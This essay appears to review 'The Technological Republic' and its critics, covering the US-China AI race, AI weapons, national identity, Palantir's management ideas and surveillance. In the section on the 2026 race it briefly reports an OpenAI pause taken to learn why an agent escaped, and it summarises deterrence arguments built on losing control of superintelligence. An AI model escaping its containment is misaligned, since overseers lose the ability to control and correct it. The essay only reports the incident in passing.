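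### The new Manhattan Project

Hartung quotes the book as saying that the proposed project's purpose is to "retain exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield". He objects that this control can't last. American strategists once hoped for a permanent nuclear advantage, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and China has the money and talent to compete in AI. He also lists earlier technologies that were supposed to win wars, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to Reagan's missile shield, and expects AI weapons to disappoint similarly. That record is a reason for caution about the claims made for AI weapons, though it doesn't establish that every new weapon will fail.

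Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) add in *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine* that leaders who expect fewer American casualties may be more tempted to go to war. They quote an interview in which Karp says the way to stop war is to have the best technology and frighten adversaries with it. In the book, he and Zamiska write that increasingly autonomous weapons are coming anyway, and that the question is whether America will preserve peace "or be left utterly exposed".

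The argument that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever America does is a strong reply to someone who wants the United States to give them up unilaterally. But it undermines the aim of exclusive control, because nobody can have a monopoly on weapons that adversaries will also build. Karp and Zamiska would do better to rely on the more modest goal in both the 2023 essay and the Semafor excerpt, which is to "maintain an advantage" over adversaries.

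Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a different Manhattan Project, one to build superintelligence and give the United States a monopoly on power. They expect that China would see the data center by satellite and act before learning whether the Americans had succeeded or lost control. It would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps missiles. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It depends on a government knowing when a rival is close to superintelligence, and the Modern War Institute doubts that a government will know.

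The three men favor AI weapons, so their objection doesn't apply to the drones and targeting systems that Karp and Zamiska mainly have in mind. It does apply to the extent that "the most sophisticated forms of AI" come from the same models that might lead to superintelligence. Claude's role in Maven shows that commercial models are already used for military work, and a rival would struggle to tell from outside whether a project was meant to produce weapons or superintelligence.

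Ferguson endorsed the book and its proposed new Manhattan Project, but by June 2026 he was arguing for arms control. In his view, a large American lead could bring on the crisis it was supposed to deter, because Beijing might reasonably fear an American attack while its own systems are inferior. It might then act first by taking political control of the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. China could do this without an invasion, for instance by asserting a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports.

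Karp and Zamiska want allies to join the project, and Palantir's summary adds that Germany and Japan should rearm. Stronger allies would raise an attacker's losses and share the burden of defense. Europe had already begun to rearm, and in early 2025 Semafor expected European Union military spending to rise from under 2 percent of GDP to perhaps 3.5 percent or more. But having more troops and ships doesn't give a country control of the software that directs them. *The Algorithmic Deterrent*, Carneiro's paper for the British defense institute RUSI, raises this as a question of sovereignty for states without "algorithmic independence". An ally that rents its deterrent from an American company depends on that company as well as on Washington.

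### The race in 2026

The United States narrowly leads China in AI. In June Ferguson put the lead at six months or more, because American companies had models exceptionally good at finding software flaws and China had none. In December Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Neither figure measures weapons, and Raschka's excludes models that companies keep to themselves or share with only a few customers.

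Karp and Zamiska were therefore right that adversaries would proceed. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and the same figures make exclusive control look even less realistic now. They also strengthen Karp's case against the pause he rejected in 2023, because if American companies stopped for six months today and Chinese ones carried on, the public lead would disappear.

Shorter pauses give up less of a lead. OpenAI's pause in September ran from the 20th to October 1, by the company's account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and Axios had reported a two-week halt to some of its training in August. Constantin reports that OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but eleven days is a small part of a three-month lead. A country may sensibly accept a short delay to find out why an agent escaped.

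The companies have since begun to discuss slowing down together. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to pass a given score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, though he admitted they would help competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

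OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30, and four days later Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. The score doesn't cover the later stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit and still build a much more capable system.

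The proposed limits do not amount to disarmament. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts that "countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". The limits concern general ability, and software that guides a drone to a tank could fall far below them. A government could agree to cap the most advanced models and still buy most of the weapons that Karp and Zamiska want.

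Karp and Zamiska's objection to restraint is harder to answer when it comes to China. Altman and Brockman say that every leading laboratory should be willing to accept their commitment, but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Ferguson sees little sign of an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing. Until there is one, Karp and Zamiska can fairly say that a limit observed only by American companies would not restrain China.

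## National belief, and Palantir as the model for renewal

Karp and Zamiska think weapons alone can't defend a country, because its people must first believe it deserves defending. In their argument, "soft belief" refers both to this shared conviction, which gives engineers a reason to build weapons and voters a reason to pay for them, and to the weakness they see in it. Karp and Zamiska complain in the preface that many leaders learn that "belief itself is the enemy" and that believing in nothing, except perhaps oneself, is the surest way to get ahead.

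The book's epigraph, from the philosopher Michael Sandel, connects the two readings: "Fundamentalists rush in where liberals fear to tread." Moderate people who won't say what they value leave that to less moderate people. Karp and Zamiska therefore see weak conviction as the problem and want to fix it with shared conviction.

### The gap after the 1960s

Karp and Zamiska blame this weakness on the 1960s and 1970s, when critics took apart the old Western identity and left a gap for the consumer market to fill. They accept the attack on privilege and agree that driving religion out of public life was a victory for inclusion. But they complain that a highly educated elite learned what to oppose without learning what to support.

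Quillette, an online magazine, published two sympathetic reviews. One of them, *Deprograming Patriotism*, recalls an argument by Peter Thiel that supports this picture. Google gave up Project Maven after its staff protested, but the same staff had not objected when it opened an AI laboratory in Beijing, although China requires civilian researchers to share their work with its army. Thiel co-founded Palantir, so he isn't neutral. The contrast still suggests that Google's engineers felt little attachment to their own country's side, though it doesn't show that the 1960s were the cause.

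The dates are a problem for that explanation. Karp and Zamiska themselves say that thousands of people were still making weapons in Silicon Valley in the 1990s, more than twenty years after the cultural revolt. They could answer that new attitudes take a generation to reach the top of an industry. But the end of the Cold War fits the timing at least as well, and it would have left engineers with less military work whatever they believed.

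In *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, a review essay for the journal American Affairs, Tanner Greer (2025) shares Karp and Zamiska's techno-nationalism, the view that a country's technology industry should serve national power first. He finds that the richest Americans before the Civil War closely resembled the tech elite that Karp and Zamiska describe. They distrusted nationalism and put their money wherever it earned most. New York merchants financed the cotton trade, and New England mill owners depended on Southern plantations. This longer history is harder for Karp and Zamiska to accommodate, because the earlier elite distrusted nationalism long before the critics of the 1960s wrote.

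The war changed this, according to Greer. Between a third and a half of each Harvard class from 1855 to 1861 went to fight, and Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. said he learned while serving that "Boston is just one city in America". Industrialists and bankers grew rich by supplying and financing the Union. Afterward, Republican governments gave them tariffs and land for railroads, and their sons learned in boarding schools and clubs to think of themselves as a national class. This class's patriotism rested on shared experience and money.

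Geoff Kabaservice of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, disputes part of this. In *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment* (2026), he argues that Greer exaggerates how united these men were, since their companies competed viciously and their excesses provoked decades of revolt. He prefers the elite of 1940 to 1970, which the Depression and the Second World War had chastened and which let in more talented outsiders. That is roughly the period Karp and Zamiska admire. But on either account, a catastrophe did much to form the elite, so neither offers much guidance on how to create one deliberately.

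Anna Gát gives a different account in Quillette's other review, *How Alex Karp Defeated European Defeatism*. In her reading, American universities imported critical theory, a school of social criticism developed by European thinkers such as Theodor Adorno, whose continent had just been ruined by war. The theory taught suspicion of ambition and technology, which made much more sense in a defeated Europe than in a victorious America. This could explain the mood of some humanities departments, but it is less convincing about engineers, most of whom studied other subjects. The book's own figures, which Hollis Robbins quotes in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, show that the humanities' share of graduating students fell from 14 percent in 1966 to 7 percent in 2010.

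Robbins, a scholar of American literature, agrees with much of the diagnosis but objects that Karp and Zamiska blame "the market" for the decline of the humanities, as if nobody had made the decisions. She points to university leaders who told students that entrepreneurship mattered more than history or philosophy. She also quotes Adam Smith's 1776 remark that a merchant "is not necessarily the citizen of any particular country". If that was already true in Smith's time, the market may have gained its influence without a cultural gap to fill.

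Recent events also favor the material explanation. Most of the large AI companies returned to defense work between 2024 and 2026 without a prior revival of national belief. They had large contracts to win and faced a government willing to punish refusal. Karp and Zamiska may still be right that a partnership based on money won't survive a hard war, but that is a different claim from their explanation of why engineers turned away from defense work.

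### What they want to restore

Karp and Zamiska write that "the old means of manufacturing a nation" have withered, in a passage that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. The means they list are civic education, compulsory military service, religion, a shared language and a free press. They want a new common culture, built from history, heroes and shared stories, to serve the same purpose. Their examples of how a state might do this include Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, who led the country for its first decades.

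Greer says the only concrete proposal in "The Technological Republic" is that top universities should again require a core curriculum in the Western tradition. He calls this "thin gruel". He argues that John Calhoun, the South Carolina senator who defended slavery and states' rights against the Union, lacked national feeling, but not "for want of reading Plato and Homer".

Greer overlooks national service. In its 22-point summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Palantir calls it "a universal duty" and suggests that America fight its next war only if everyone shares the risk. The draft ended in 1973, and Karp and Zamiska believe that political elites have since sent other people to fight for them. Their idea follows one from Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman from New York who wanted to bring the draft back. Palantir asks only that the country "seriously consider" the change.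 Still, Greer's own history supports this proposal more than Palantir's others, since Holmes got his national feeling from the army rather than from what he read at Harvard.

Service doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Aaron Voloj Dessauer, in *America's Discontent with Democracy*, cites Israel, partly for its compulsory service, as an example of the cohesion that Karp and Zamiska want. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, about 360,000 reservists reported for duty. But for the previous nine months, tens of thousands of Israelis had demonstrated every week against their government's judicial reforms, and many reservists had resigned in protest. Conscription may have helped Israelis unite against an attack, but it had not settled their disagreement about what kind of country they wanted.

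Palantir's summary condemns the "pervasive intolerance of religious belief in certain circles" but doesn't ask anyone to be religious. *Technological Nationalism*, a review in the religious conservative magazine First Things, welcomes the national project but faults the book for mentioning God only sparingly and marriage and family not at all. Greer makes a similar complaint on practical grounds, arguing that an elite that hopes to last has to raise and educate its successors.

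Greer's most damaging criticism is that Karp and Zamiska call for a "reassertion of national culture and values" but never say which values they mean. In *Book Notes* (2025), a shorter post on his blog, The Scholar's Stage, he writes that he often wanted to shake Karp and yell, "Tell me something you actually believe!" Dessauer, who admires the book, also finds that it doesn't fully articulate a shared vision.

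Greer goes too far when he writes that Karp and Zamiska take no position on any meaningful issue, since they take clear ones on conscription, police software and the pay of public servants. But these positions are mostly about how to make a country strong. Greer's examples concern what that strength is for, such as whom America should admit as skilled immigrants and what principles should govern the relationship between AI and American democracy. Karp and Zamiska could reply that the preface promises only to prompt a discussion, but that is a modest aim given that they accuse other leaders of being too timid to state their beliefs.

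### Bees, actors and the Five Whys

Karp and Zamiska are much more specific about how to run an organization. They begin with the Eck swarm, a colony of honeybees whose scouts danced to report possible nesting sites. According to Robbins's summary of the chapter, the animals at the edge of a bee swarm or a flock of starlings guide the movement of the whole group. The lesson for a company is to give more power to the people closest to a problem, who are often far from headquarters.

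Palantir gives new employees *Impro*, Keith Johnstone's 1979 book on improvisational theater. The aim is a culture in which managers treat rank as a tool they can use or set aside. Karp and Zamiska, who don't claim to have abolished hierarchy, care about how quickly a company can rearrange it and how much of the company's energy goes into self-promotion, according to the passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in his Econlib review.

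Karp and Zamiska next draw on the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked people to match the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room, all in on the experiment, had given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group despite the evidence of their own eyes. Stanley Milgram later tested whether people would obey an authority who told them to give another person electric shocks. Karp and Zamiska conclude that good engineering depends on people who resist such pressure.

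They apply this to the engineers who avoid military work, asking why anyone would risk the disapproval of friends. Some engineers probably stay away for that reason. But others, like the Google employees who protested against Maven, defied their own management, and Milgram's experiment is a warning about people who obey authority. In 2025 thirteen former Palantir employees published an open letter criticizing the company's work for the Trump administration. A company that prizes dissent should be able to count them among its successes.

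The "Five Whys" come from Taiichi Ohno, an engineer at Toyota. When something goes wrong, the investigator asks why, then asks why again about each answer, until the underlying cause appears. Take a software update that ships late:

1. The update was late because the engineers had too little time to review the code.
2. They had too little time because the team had lost several people.
3. It had lost them because a manager moved part of its budget to another project.
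4. The manager did that because the company's bonuses favored the other project.
5. The bonuses favored it because two senior executives had never agreed on their priorities.

Scolding the engineers would have fixed nothing, and the next update would also have been late. Kling thinks the point of the method is to examine the system instead of finding someone to blame.

The method has limits even inside a company. *Why ask why* (2026), a guide from the American Institute of Architects, warns that different people may arrive at different answers and that the method works best for simple process problems with few causes. In the example, someone might have answered the second question by saying that the engineers worked slowly, and the remaining questions would have led to a different cause.

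### A company and a republic

Karp and Zamiska think these habits could transform government. They want officials to care about results more than "theater", to trust people at the margins and to set aside "vain theological debates" for the sake of imperfect progress. Their main example is Palantir's experience in Afghanistan, where soldiers asked for its software to help them anticipate roadside bombs. One officer wrote that going without it had meant "unnecessary risk to the force". The Army preferred a system from a large contractor, and Dessauer writes that the military began to consider commercial alternatives only after Palantir and SpaceX sued.

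The Five Whys would work well on the first part of that problem. Soldiers lacked the software because the Army hadn't bought it, and the Army hadn't bought it partly because its purchasing rules favored building a new system. But one reason the rules are so cumbersome is that legislators wanted to stop officials from handing contracts to their friends. That was a deliberate choice between speed and fairness, and asking why again won't settle it. The two executives in the example at least wanted the same company to succeed, whereas voters disagree about what the state should do.

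Karp and Zamiska's discussion of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built America's nuclear navy, shows a difficulty with using a company as a model for government. Rickover accepted gifts from a military contractor, and they argue that the public is too unforgiving of such lapses in effective people. A company's owners can be lenient because the money is theirs, but taxpayers may reasonably be stricter, particularly when the people urging leniency work for Palantir, itself a military contractor.

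They also want an "ownership society", in which leaders have a personal stake in success, and they cite figures showing that companies led by their founders gave investors better returns from 1990 to 2014. They attribute this partly to founders having some protection from the market's misjudgments. The equivalent for a government would be protection from the voters, which would be odd in a republic. The figures also don't show that the founders' habits caused the returns, since a founder is more likely to keep control of a company that is already doing well.

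Karp and Zamiska's best reply is that democracies also depend on results. They cite the philosopher Jürgen Habermas on how a government can lose its legitimacy if it fails to keep its promises, and they expect voters to forgive many failings but not a lasting failure to deliver security and essential services. This is largely true, and a state that can't buy working software is in trouble. But voters also want a say in what the state delivers and the power to dismiss those in charge. Kling asks what role a partnership between engineers and politicians "would leave for the rest of us". The Acton Institute's *Our Technofounder Future* asks whether "rule by a technocratic elite" is the cure for a conformist culture. Karp and Zamiska never propose weakening elections, but they don't answer Kling's question.

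### The charge of self-interest

If the government took the advice in *The Technological Republic*, it would probably buy more from Palantir. Tom MacWright, who reviewed the book on his blog (MacWright 2026), calls it a sales pitch that tells customers how much other customers like the product and warns that the enemy will get a better one. He also notes that the book often lists military software with medicine and education, which makes it sound like one more public service.

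Karp had addressed this objection in his 2023 essay, writing that the interests of Palantir and the United States are aligned. In the book's preface, he and Zamiska acknowledge that mixing business with national purpose makes people uneasy, but answer that "purity comes at a cost". If everyone with something to sell kept quiet, the public would lose the advice of the people who know the technology best.

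That is a fair reason to let them speak, but it is a stronger claim to say that the company's interests align with the country's. Governments supplied a little over half of Palantir's revenue in 2024. Both the company and the country gain when good software saves soldiers' lives. Their interests diverge when the Pentagon could do without a system, buy it for less elsewhere, or stay out of a war. MacWright objects to a passage in *The Technological Republic* that says the country can go on debating whether a war is right while it equips the soldiers fighting it. Soldiers do deserve proper equipment even in a bad war, but the supplier gets paid whether or not the war is right.

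None of this makes the arguments false, and salesmanship doesn't explain everything in the book. A company that only wanted contracts would hardly have published opinions about inferior cultures that led European critics to call for a boycott. The conflict of interest matters most where readers have to take Palantir's word, as with much of the Afghanistan story.

### Surveillance and individual rights

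In its preface, *The Technological Republic* credits the rise of Silicon Valley to the protection of "individual rights against state encroachment", which took its modern form in the West. Palantir's software makes some kinds of encroachment much easier, because officials can learn far more about a person when they can search tax, travel and police records together.

Karp and Zamiska discuss police software more directly than immigration. They write that when Amazon stopped police departments from using its facial recognition software, critics should have asked whether its proper use could reduce violence. For many critics, they argue, the lives of the thousands of Americans murdered every year "hardly seemed to matter much in the moral calculus". They call opposition to such technology a "luxury belief", Rob Henderson's term for an opinion that does little harm to the comfortable people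 who hold it but hurts poorer people.

The argument has some merit, since people in safe neighborhoods have less to lose by opposing police technology. But MacWright points out that the passage offers no evidence that facial recognition reduces murder. It also doesn't distinguish proper use from abuse, which was the critics' concern. According to Robbins, Karp and Zamiska discuss in the same chapter the Western principle that it is better to let some guilty people go free than to imprison an innocent one. A society that holds this principle accepts worse results to protect individual rights, and that choice is hard to justify under the ethic "oriented around results" that they recommend.

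Immigration enforcement has made the issue more pressing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in April 2026 that Congress was examining ICE's use of Palantir's technology more closely. The argument from murder is of limited use here, because most of the people a deportation system tracks are not suspected murderers. Karp describes himself as an "immigration skeptic". A government is entitled to enforce its immigration laws, but whether it does so without violating rights depends on procedures that an engineer in a hurry may dismiss as theater: who can search the data, for what purpose, and how a person can correct a mistake.

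### Culture, nationalism and fascism

Critics make their harshest accusations about the last two points of Palantir's summary. In point 21, Palantir objects to a "new dogma" that all cultures are equal, saying that some "have produced wonders" while others have proved "regressive and harmful". In point 22, it urges readers to resist "the shallow temptation of a vacant and hollow pluralism". It says that for half a century the West has declined to define national cultures in the name of inclusivity, and asks, "But inclusion into what?"

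Critics read these points together with the rest of the list. A Werd.io commentary that borrows Palantir's title, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, calls the company's ideology "pro-fascist", citing hard-right nationalism, remilitarization, an implied ranking of cultures and the fusion of Silicon Valley with the security state. DW observed that the points about culture and pluralism resonate with the ideology of Trump's MAGA movement.

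"Nationalist" is a fair description of the summary, but "fascist" is not. Historical fascists did glorify the nation, rank peoples and turn industry to war, but they also abolished elections, crushed opposition and celebrated violence, and the summary contains nothing of that kind. It refers to "free and democratic societies" and praises America for advancing "progressive values" and giving opportunities to people outside the hereditary elite. Its call for universal service is meant to make leaders slower to go to war. In the preface, Karp and Zamiska start from a commitment to liberalism and individual rights.

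The point about cultures is still a bad one. Most people would agree that some customs are harmful, and this can be said without contempt for anyone. But Palantir names no culture, gives no standard for judging one and doesn't say what should follow from the judgment. Readers have to fill in the gaps, and they know that Palantir helps the government find people to deport. The wording has also caused confusion. Palantir's text reads "All cultures are now equal", an ironic statement of the dogma it rejects, and the sentences that follow make sense only with "now". Robbins quotes the line from the book as "All cultures are not equal", which turns it into a direct assertion.

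"Inclusion into what?" is a better question than its critics admit, because immigrants need to know what they are joining. Dessauer suggests an answer from the political theorist Steven Smith, an "enlightened patriotism" that combines loyalty to the country with honesty about its faults. Such a patriot might sometimes refuse to cooperate with the government, and Dessauer asks when that would be right. The question became more urgent soon after the book appeared, when President Trump and Vice President Vance berated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at the White House. The Bulwark, an American magazine critical of Trump, wrote that the meeting cast doubt on the idea of "the West". Karp and Zamiska ask engineers to serve both the American state and Western values, but they give little guidance for when the two conflict.
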